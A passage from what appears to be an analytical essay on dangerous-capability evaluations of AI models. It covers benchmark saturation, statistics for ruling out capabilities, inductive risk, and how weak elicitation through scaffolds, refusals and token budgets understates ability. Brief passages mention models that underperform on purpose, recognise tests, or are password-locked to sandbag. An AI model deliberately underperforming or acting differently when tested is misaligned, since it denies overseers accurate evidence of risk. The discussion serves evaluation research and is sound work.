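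Barrett and colleagues also judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini could not match the stealth of top humans on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would not match them in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

### When models pass the easy tests

A rule-out test is useful only while models fail it. EvalEval Coalition (2026) examined 60 AI benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, where the best models score near the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months.

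OpenAI reported results for o3, a 2025 model, on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one test as nearing saturation, and o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* concludes that these results certainly don't seem to rule out dangerous capabilities. The results don't prove that o3 is dangerous either, so the question remains open. If evaluators assume a capability is present until it is ruled out, that open question counts against the developer.

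Writing harder tests helps rule out a dangerous capability only up to a point. As a task gets harder, it becomes more likely that an attacker could do without it, so a model's failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability. The hardest useful rule-out test is the hardest task that *every* attacker would need the model to do. Once a model passes that test, any harder one will resemble searching for an unknown flaw, which most capable models would fail.

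Clymer and colleagues foresaw this. They rate inability arguments as strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on "scalability", which is how well an argument still applies to very capable systems. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the capabilities on any list of dangerous ones. They expect developers to turn to control arguments, which are arguments that the measures around the model prevent it from causing the harm, and later to arguments that the model can be trusted.

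That change is under way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the Google DeepMind case to rely mainly on control. Many of the remaining doubts would defeat an argument based on inability alone, and the paper describes the case for dropping the inability part altogether as strong. METR's methods have also changed. METR (2026) found that its time-horizon measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on METR's methodological choices. In METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the main questions are whether a developer's models misbehave, whether they could get away with serious harm, and how much they are speeding up AI research.

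Developers can still argue that a risk is low once easy tests can no longer rule out the capability, but it is harder to do so convincingly. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

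None of this refutes the presence default. If tests can no longer rule a capability out, supporters of this default will say that the company should assume the model has it and build safeguards accordingly. But they have to accept more false alarms. For example, no biology quiz could have ruled out the capability in the models used in the laboratory trial with novices, and only a slow and expensive trial could supply evidence that they lacked it.

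### Proof and a stated level of confidence

Evaluators who assume a capability is present can rule it out without proof beyond all doubt, and few supporters of this default ask for such proof. *AI Risk Skepticism* concedes that complete proof is unlikely in some domains. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as showing that the probability of catastrophe over a stated period is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%.

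Part of the standard can be made exact. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim of absence as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at least as often as some threshold rate *p*₀, and testers try to reject it. If the model fails all of *n* independent attempts, they can reject it with 95% confidence when

(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The company's ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. To rule out a rate of 1% or more, it would need 299 failures in a row. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 or more, it would need about 300,000. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show that testers can cut the number of attempts by up to 40%, on average, by checking results as they come in, but that would still leave too many attempts to be practical for a long task. Kaur checked eight sets of tests against a similar limit and found them large enough to certify safety from common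 harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Rule-out tests partly avoid this difficulty. If a capable model would pass an easy task that the full attack requires nine times out of ten, it would fail three independent attempts only once in a thousand. Three failures are then better evidence that the model lacks the capability than a long run of failures at the full attack, provided that the task is necessary and the test works.

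No number of attempts can establish those two conditions, and any overall level of confidence has to account for doubt about them. Goemans and colleagues declined to put a numerical limit on the overall risk because they thought it would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet deliver, but they proposed that developers eventually attach a probability to each claim in the argument. Until then, "a stated level of confidence" will often mean the considered judgment of experts who have seen the assumptions written down.

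A weak model can meet the standard of affirmative safety, but a strong one may be unable to. *Taking control* says that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety, and suggests that companies may have to invent new ways to do so. Critics take this as evidence that the standard is unreasonable. Barnett and Thiergart would instead stop development until someone can justify the assumptions. Their position is consistent, but it makes assuming a capability present only as attractive as the pause this would require.

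## The case for letting the costs of error and the strength of the test decide

Supporters of the third view would rather estimate the consequences of each error and the strength of the test than argue about who carries the burden of proof.

The view comes from the philosophical idea of *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of the argument in 1953. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates this with a lot of polio vaccine and a lot of ball bearings for roller skates. Inspectors find nothing wrong in a sample from either lot. Even if both lots are equally likely to be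 sound, it can be right to ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine, because live virus in a vaccine does far more harm than a faulty bearing.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) applies the idea to studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false positives, which lead to needless regulation at industry's expense, but more false negatives, which lead to weak regulation that harms public health. Reducing both errors at once requires a better test, and better tests are expensive. A two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, and groups of 50 rats were still too small to reveal a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate.

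Douglas also shows that such choices come up before anyone calculates anything. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts had to settle their disagreements by majority vote. Similarly, when a model breaks into the first machine and then runs out of time, evaluators have to decide whether that counts as a success.

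### The decision rule

Suppose the company can either release its model without extra safeguards or restrict it. Let *P* be the probability, given the test results, that the model has the capability. If the company releases the model, its expected cost is *P* times the cost of a missed capability. If it restricts the model, its expected cost is (1 − *P*) times the cost of a false alarm. It should release when

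*P* × (cost of a missed capability) ≤ (1 − *P*) × (cost of a false alarm).

Let *L* be the cost of a missed capability divided by the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives

*P* / (1 − *P*) ≤ 1/*L*.

The left side is the odds that the model has the capability, so the company should release when those odds are at most 1/*L*. Kaur uses this rule to work out how strong a null result has to be. A test result changes the odds through its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of getting that result from a model with the capability, divided by the probability of getting it from a model without. The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The company can therefore release after a null result if

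likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (*L* × prior odds).

If missing a capability is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the company starts from even odds that the model has the capability, a null result has to multiply those odds by 1/100 or less to justify treating the model as lacking it. The probability that the model has the capability is then about 1% or less.

Both defaults are special cases of this rule. Before any test, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the company may release untested if *L* times the prior odds is at most 1. A spreadsheet program easily meets that condition. If the odds that it could help a novice make a pathogen are one in a million, it would need testing only if *L* exceeded a million. A model that already beats most virologists at troubleshooting has much higher prior odds, so the same *L* makes the product far greater than 1. On this view, no single default is right for all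 models, because the product differs from one model to the next.

Drug regulation offers a worked precedent. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used US data on the burden of each disease to calculate the error rates that would minimise the expected cost of drug approval. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. They put the best limit at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which they treat as a terminal illness with no existing therapy, but found that 2.5% was already too lax for prostate cancer. The calculation can therefore favour either speed or caution, depending on the disease. It is harder to repeat for AI, because statisticians have long records of deaths from cancer and nothing comparable for catastrophes caused by models.

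### What a run of failures is worth

Suppose the company runs 30 independent attempts at the network attack, the model fails them all, and the company applies Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail 30 times in a row with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. That is below the conventional 5% level, so the company can reject a success rate of 10% or more. It cannot reject a rate of 5%, because 0.95³⁰ is about 0.21.

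*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the exact upper limit on the success rate after *n* failures and no successes as 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is the significance level. For 30 failures at the 5% level, the limit is 9.5%. The rule of three approximates the 95% upper limit as about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. By this rule, 30 failures give a limit of 10% and 300 give 1%. The rule overstates the limit for short runs, giving 30% after ten failures when the exact limit is 26%.

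The threshold rate in such a test should depend on how many attempts an attacker can make. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, someone who can run it a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

A model can pass a test at the 5% level without satisfying the decision rule. If a model without the capability would always fail, 30 failures have a likelihood ratio of 0.042. From even odds, that leaves a 4% probability that the model has the capability, which is too high if *L* is 100. The company would need 44 failures in a row. Anyone who starts from even odds and releases a model because it passed at exactly the 5% level is acting as if a missed capability were only 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

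*L* also varies with the safeguard. Withholding a harmless model from everyone is a serious mistake, so *L* might be 20. A narrow filter barely affects harmless users, so *L* might be 1,000. After 30 failures the odds are 0.042, which is too low to justify withholding the model (below 1/20) but high enough to justify the filter (above 1/1,000). The company should then release the model with the filter on. Neither fixed default gives an answer this specific. Releasing the model with a filter also partly meets the complaint that false alarms deprive biologists and security defenders of help.

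When the null hypothesis is presence, a test's power is its chance of clearing a harmless model, so low power leads to false alarms. Suppose the company demands 29 failures in a row, the fewest that reject a 10% success rate. A model that succeeds by luck on 1% of attempts would have a 25% chance of succeeding at least once and being restricted. The company could instead run 61 attempts and allow up to two successes. It would still clear a model with a 10% success rate less than 5% of the time, but would clear the 1% model about 98% of the time.

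### Stopping early and testing for many capabilities

Sixty-one attempts at a long task are expensive, and the outcome is often clear before the last one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The testers compare two success rates, say 10% and 1%, and keep a running score of how strongly the results favour the lower one. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each success divides it by 10. If the testers accept a 5% chance of each kind of error, they stop and declare the capability absent when the score reaches 19, or present when it falls to 1/19.

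The testers can stop after 31 failures in a row. If the model succeeds once, they need 56 failures in total. For a model with a true success rate of 1%, the test takes about 40 attempts on average, roughly a third fewer than the 61 in the fixed test.

Testers cannot get the same saving by running an ordinary significance test after every attempt and stopping as soon as it gives the answer they want. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and each check adds another chance of error. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025) discusses how repeated testing affects error rates. Wald's limits account for the repeated checks.

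The sequential test has its own weakness, because someone has to pick the lower rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on testing automated cars, calls one way of deriving this second hypothesis arbitrary, though it has a large effect on how much testing is needed. The same is true here. If the testers compare 10% with 5% instead of 1%, they need 55 straight failures instead of 31.

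Companies also test for several capabilities at once. If a model had ten dangerous capabilities, each at exactly the threshold rate, ten separate tests at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the ten tests, which raises the number of consecutive failures needed to clear each capability from 29 to 51.

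Vaccaro and colleagues warn against strict corrections of this kind in uplift studies, because they can hide real risks. This is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's advice because the null hypotheses differ. An uplift study normally starts from the hypothesis that the model gives no help, so a stricter test makes danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start from the hypothesis that the dangerous capability is present, so a stricter test requires more evidence to rule it out.

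### Rare successes and related prompts

Kaur's own calculations concern red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful outputs from a model, but the formulas also apply to attempts at a dangerous task. The table shows how many failures in a row would multiply the odds by 1/100, the reduction the company needs if it starts from even odds with an *L* of 100.

| Success rate of a dangerous model | Chance that it fails all of 520 attempts | Failures needed if a safe model succeeds half as often | Failures needed if a safe model never succeeds |
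|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 92,097 | 46,050 |

(The last column applies Kaur's formula with the safe model's rate set to zero.)

Kaur calculates sample sizes by assuming that an acceptable model still produces half as many harmful outputs as an unacceptable one. That assumption suits red-teaming, where a new model is often an improvement on an old one. For a capability that a harmless model lacks completely, about half as many attempts are enough.

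The 520 attempts in the second column match the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Kaur uses "false certification" for the chance that a dangerous model passes such a test without a single harmful output. Keeping that chance below 5% at a harm rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts. The name is slightly misleading, because the share of passing models that are dangerous also depends on how many of the models were dangerous to begin with. A false certification rate of 59.4% therefore does not mean that 59.4% of the models that pass are dangerous, which is why the decision rule needs prior odds.

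Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than showing that one model's rate is below a limit. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model's harm rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. A test using AdvBench would detect that improvement only 22.6% of the time, although AdvBench has enough prompts to keep the chance of falsely certifying a model below 5% when its harm rate is 1%.

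Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% and finds that, with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520, so producing only one is also evidence for the lower rate. The result therefore doesn't imply that a company can outweigh one bad incident with a clean test. To assess whether a model can do something at all, Kaur gives a different formula, in which a reproduced success multiplies the odds that it can by 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false positive. If cheating or faulty scoring would produce an apparent success 2% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds by 50.

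All these figures assume independent attempts. Writers of benchmarks often produce families of prompts from one template, and a model that fails one prompt tends to fail its relatives. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then worth about 153 unrelated ones, and by the rule of three the upper limit on the harm rate rises from about 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly when testers need an exact limit.

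The correction matters a great deal for the company's ten failures because all ten attempts used the same mock network. If a missing tool caused every attempt to fail, the correlation is 1, the divisor is 10, and the company has in effect made one attempt. Similarly, an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each responding to the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, with another expert or at least no memory of the first trial.

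Published results often leave out what readers need to make this correction. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts to Claude 2, a 2023 model, had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur notes that the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and that Anthropic did not report how many of those responses were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful response (between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what matters to users.

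### Success rates on capable and incapable models

Kaur calculates how informative a failure is from two rates. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a test procedure gets a success from a model that has the capability, and *q*₀ the probability that it gets an apparent success from a model that lacks it, perhaps because the task is too easy or the model can cheat. The likelihood ratio of *n* independent failures is

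((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ.

The next table applies the formula to the invented login test, the invented search for an unknown flaw, and two hypothetical red-teaming campaigns from Kaur.

| Procedure | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Each failure multiplies the odds by | Failures needed to reach 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in with a known password | 99% | 70% | 0.03 | 2 |
| Finding an unknown flaw | 20% | 1% | 0.81 | 22 |
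| Discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3 |
| Undiscriminating campaign | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 12 |

Both campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models, so a company that reported only this figure would make them look equally good. Yet five failures of the undiscriminating campaign are slightly weaker evidence that a model is safe than one failure of the discriminating campaign. (A caption in Kaur's paper puts a difference of this kind at two orders of magnitude, but the paper's numbers do not support that.) If a benchmark draws harmful outputs from a dangerous model once in a thousand prompts, and from a safe one half as often, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful output to equal one failure of the discriminating campaign. A company with a limited budget therefore usually gains more by improving its test than by repeating it.

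The testers cannot learn *q*₁ from the model they are testing, because they don't yet know whether it has the capability. They need to run the procedure on a positive control and report how often it succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such controls but almost none report the rate, and that without it nobody can weigh a null result. One possible control is a password-locked model, which developers have trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password.

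Toxicologists have had the same argument. *Flawed Experimental design* (2010) criticises a study that found no effect from low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical that can act like the hormone oestrogen. The researchers had used a breed of rat that was relatively insensitive even to a known oestrogen. The US National Toxicology Program had advised choosing animals that respond to positive controls, rather than choosing them for "convenience and familiarity". A rat that hardly reacts to oestrogen would show no effect from bisphenol A whether or not the chemical was harmful.

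A few successes on the control are not enough to estimate *q*₁ precisely. If the procedure succeeds in nine of ten attempts, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Assuming a model without the capability always fails, three failures multiply the odds by 0.001 if *q*₁ is 90%, but by about 0.09 if it is 56%, which is too weak for the company's rule. *q*₀ can be even harder to estimate, because testers need a model they know to be harmless. Kaur advises using the highest plausible value, which may understate the strength of the null result.

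The control must also resemble the tested model. If the tested model recognises a test and underperforms but the control does not, the measured *q*₁ is too high and the null result is weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

### Why more attempts cannot repair weak elicitation

More attempts reduce the effect of chance. They do nothing about a mistake that all the attempts share. Suppose there is some probability *w* that the testers' prompts and tools are so badly suited to the model that it would fail every attempt even if it had the capability. Otherwise, a capable model would succeed 10% of the time. The probability that a capable model fails *n* times in a row is then

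*w* + (1 − *w*) × 0.9ⁿ.

As *n* grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and the first part stays the same. If a model without the capability always fails, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below *w*.

| Failures in a row | Probability of the capability if elicitation surely worked | If there is a 5% chance that it failed | If there is a 20% chance that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 28% | 32% |
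| 30 | 4% | 8% | 19% |
| 44 | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| 300 | Almost 0% | 5% | 17% |

The table starts from even odds. With a 20% chance that elicitation failed, increasing the number of attempts from 44 to 300 makes almost no difference. For a company with an *L* of 100, even a million failed attempts would not be enough to justify releasing this model. The company would first have to reduce *w* to about 1%, by trying different scaffolds, bringing in testers who work separately, or training the model on the task.

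The same holds for the choice of tasks. A clean result on one set of tasks sets no limit on what happens with others unless something links the two. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when testers can generalize from a sample of tasks to the whole family. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The comparison is limited because most of those users were not attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

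### Who sets the costs and the prior odds

Critics of the decision rule usually complain that its users can choose the inputs to get the answer they want. A company might say that a missed capability is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, and that the odds of the capability are one to nine. A null result then has to multiply the odds by 0.9 or less, and a single failed attempt at the network attack is enough. A regulator who applies the rule just as correctly, but sets *L* at 1,000 and starts from even odds, would demand 66 failures.

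The company also has an interest in a low *L*, because it loses sales when a false alarm delays a release, while people outside the company suffer most of the harm from a missed capability. MacGillivray (2019) describes a similar, long-standing suspicion that risk assessment in general hides value judgments or simply serves economic interests.

Part of the reply is that a decision to release implies a limit on these numbers even if nobody states them. A company that releases after ten failures has acted as if *L* times the prior odds were no more than about 3, and critics can hold it to that figure. Kaur wants the loss ratio and the prior odds stated with every published null result. Vaccaro and colleagues want testers to register their plans beforehand with national AI institutes, which would keep dangerous details confidential. A company that has to commit to its numbers before it sees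 the results has less room to adjust them. It could still choose convenient numbers at the start, so it would be better for a regulator to set *L*.

Jeffrey suggested instead that scientists report probabilities and let the people who use them decide how to act. A batch of polio vaccine might go to a doctor who treats children or to a vet who treats monkeys, and no single verdict on the batch can suit both. Evaluators could similarly report only the likelihood ratio. The 30 failures, for instance, support release for anyone who thinks *L* times the prior odds is below about 24. A government and a company could then agree on what the test found even if they disagreed about what to do.

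Rudner had anticipated this argument and replied that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This is a fair objection to the idea that evaluators can avoid judgment altogether, since they still have to estimate *q*₁ and decide whether a partial break-in counts. But they can report the result under each plausible choice, which hides far less than reporting only "no dangerous capability found".

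Some philosophers reject inductive risk itself. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue that scientists can set standards of evidence without appealing to social values, and that using them would encourage wishful thinking and make consensus harder to reach. They also distinguish between evidence that is sufficient for science and evidence that is sufficient for action. Their argument counts against evaluators who would declare a capability absent more readily because the stakes were low, but not against the decision rule, because releasing a model is an action.

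The prior odds are harder to defend than the costs of error, because nobody has a record of similar models to calculate them from. Evaluators do have some evidence about them, though. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests that, where no earlier estimate of risk exists, evaluators can choose tests based on early signs such as the training data, development methods and likely number of users. It also suggests starting with cheap rule-out tests, whose results can give a better estimate of the odds than a guess.

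Others would do without prior odds. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* likens people who audit AI to statisticians who control how often their methods err, and contrasts them with those who update probabilities. Controlling error rates avoids a dispute over prior odds, but someone still has to choose the rates, and the obvious basis is the relative harm of the errors. Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, also needs no prior odds. If a missed capability is worse than a false alarm, the rule would require a company with no test results to restrict its model, which amounts to a presence default. Applied to everything, it would also require restricting the spreadsheet program. Jeffrey thought the rule too pessimistic for general use because it treats nature as an opponent, though he allowed that extreme caution is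 sometimes right.

The disagreement about how bad each error is matters less than it appears to, because the number of attempts required grows only with the logarithm of *L*. If a capable model succeeds 10% of the time, treating a missed capability as ten times as bad adds about 22 failures to the number required, which is practical for many tasks. If a capable model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the same change adds about 2,300, which is much less practical.

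Doubt about elicitation damages this view more than doubt about costs does. The chance that elicitation failed, *w*, sets a floor that more attempts cannot lower, and testers have no agreed way to estimate it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) faces a similar problem with its model of how much AI helps attackers, whose parameters it calls highly uncertain. It argues that using such a model is generally better than having none, but warns that overly cautious assumptions risk "crying wolf". Using an uncertain model is reasonable if the decision is the same across the plausible range. But for a company with an *L* of 100 and even odds, the decision changes with *w*. About 51 failures are enough to justify release if *w* is 0.5%, and no number is enough if *w* is 2%.

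## How far tests understate what a model can do

To estimate the chance that elicitation failed, evaluators need to know how far test results usually fall short of the best performance a realistic user could obtain. This shortfall is called the elicitation gap. If it is usually small, the company's ten failures are good evidence that its model cannot carry out the network attack, and an absence default does little harm. A gap that is usually large would make those failures weak evidence and strengthen the case for a presence default.

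Some models may underperform on purpose, but most of the causes that evaluators have measured are ordinary mistakes or economies.

### Refusals, missing tools and agent software

Refusals are the easiest cause to spot because they appear in the transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 6,390 transcripts from automated tests and found both refusals and faulty tool use. How much refusals affect the results depends on whether they occur at random. Suppose a model would copy the company's file in 20% of attempts if it never refused, but it refuses half the time at random. It then succeeds in 10% of attempts, and its chance of failing ten in a row rises from 11% to 35%. If the wording of the task makes it refuse every time, that chance is 100%.

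Few studies cleanly measure how much a lack of tools lowers a model's performance. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that a model without tools keeps about 69% of its performance. But the comparison also switches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, so the change of model could explain some or all of the loss.

The evidence on agent software, or scaffolds, is better. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The other two made the model plan first. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points when attempts affected by a software fault were left out, and by 14 points when they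 were counted as wrong. ReAct also had different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data did not support this. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points across scaffolds on the harder questions, but Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, varied the most of the three, excluding faulty attempts. Evaluators therefore can't assume that better models will make up for poor scaffolds.

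However, scaffolds can also make almost no difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared models' time horizons at 50% success with METR's own scaffolds and with two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex, which their makers had optimised for their own models. When METR resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result.

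These findings are compatible because the size of each gap depends on the baseline. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found that scaffolds have a large effect, and they point out that many scaffolds would show far larger gains against a baseline that didn't allow tools. METR's baseline was already good, so its result suggests that switching to a popular product adds little to the score from a careful test, though an unknown scaffold might still add a lot.

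The METR comparison also turned up a small example of a broken task, in which the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR found this only by reading transcripts where a product had done unexpectedly badly. In January 2026 METR removed flawed tasks from its main set, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Such faults can matter even in a well-maintained set of tasks, as the 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

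### Single attempts and small budgets

Many tests give a model one chance to answer and a limited number of tokens (short pieces of text). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) relaxed both limits for six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had five runs per task in each of two conditions. After each submission, it learned whether the answer was right in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. It could submit up to 999 times, and a task usually counted as solved if any submission was correct.

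| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
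| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap because resubmitting uses tokens, so they should not be added. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, but counting a question as solved if any answer is correct overstates the ability of a model that cannot identify the correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points without it. The fairer measure depends on the attack. A hacker can usually see at once whether a break-in has worked, so the higher figure is relevant. A novice trying to grow a virus may not find out for days, and each failed try uses up materials.

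The gain from larger token budgets depends mostly on how small the usual budget was and whether the model can check its own work. Software tests already allow millions of tokens, so a further increase added little. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, even though that budget was small.

Results in hacking tests depend heavily on the token budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks of about 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these include the most worrying attacks. One of the institute's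 simulated network attacks would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

Suppose the invented company's attack is about that long and each of its ten attempts had a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A capable model would probably have run out of tokens all ten times, so the ten failures would be only slightly stronger evidence of inability than one failure.

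Even a budget of 50 million tokens may be too small to show what a model can do. In March 2026 UK AISI reported that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on such tasks were still improving at the upper token limit. However, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that in every release period, performance stopped rising past some number of tokens. A tester who reaches that point can rule out a small budget as the explanation for a failure, at least for the scaffold in use. That number has risen over time, so a budget that was once large enough may be too small for newer models.

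### Shortfalls in published tests

Companies' own reports show that these problems also affect safety decisions. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In an October 2024 entry, it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N sampling (taking the best of several answers) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step before it answers). Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and said that it had begun tracking such omissions. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing elicitation.

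A 2025 critique of company evaluation reports compares scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older model. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not account for all of the difference between testers.

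A Google DeepMind model's score on the company's only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated the same model's results to allow several attempts. According to the critique, the higher figure is closer to the model's usefulness, because people who use a model for research can often try several times and keep the best result. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a 10% success rate is probably easy to improve.

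The largest change was in Meta's hacking tests. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Yet the critique accepts that Meta's model had no dangerous hacking capability, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests could not support it. An elicitation gap leads evaluators to miss a capability only when the measured score is below the capability threshold and a realistic user could get a score above it from the model. Even a huge gap on an easy test may therefore be harmless.

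The critique's other main complaint is that companies do not explain what their scores mean. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches and summarises sources, solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges without internet access, but OpenAI did not say what score would have indicated danger. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous biological capabilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro and published results from six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks but did not say how much better, although Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three. Without a stated threshold, readers can't work out how large an elicitation gap would reverse a company's conclusion.

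The critique describes its elicitation examples as cherry-picked. These few cases show that tests sometimes greatly understate what a model can do, but not how often, so they can't establish the critique's conclusion that reported capabilities are generally well below true ones.

In one respect, the shortfall is larger in academic research, which often tests old or small models. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. They compared each tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's index of general capability, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones was growing by about four points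 a year.

Most papers did not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated them. Among the 746 that did, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Mistaken estimates may explain some of the difference, but authors who report dates may also choose better models.

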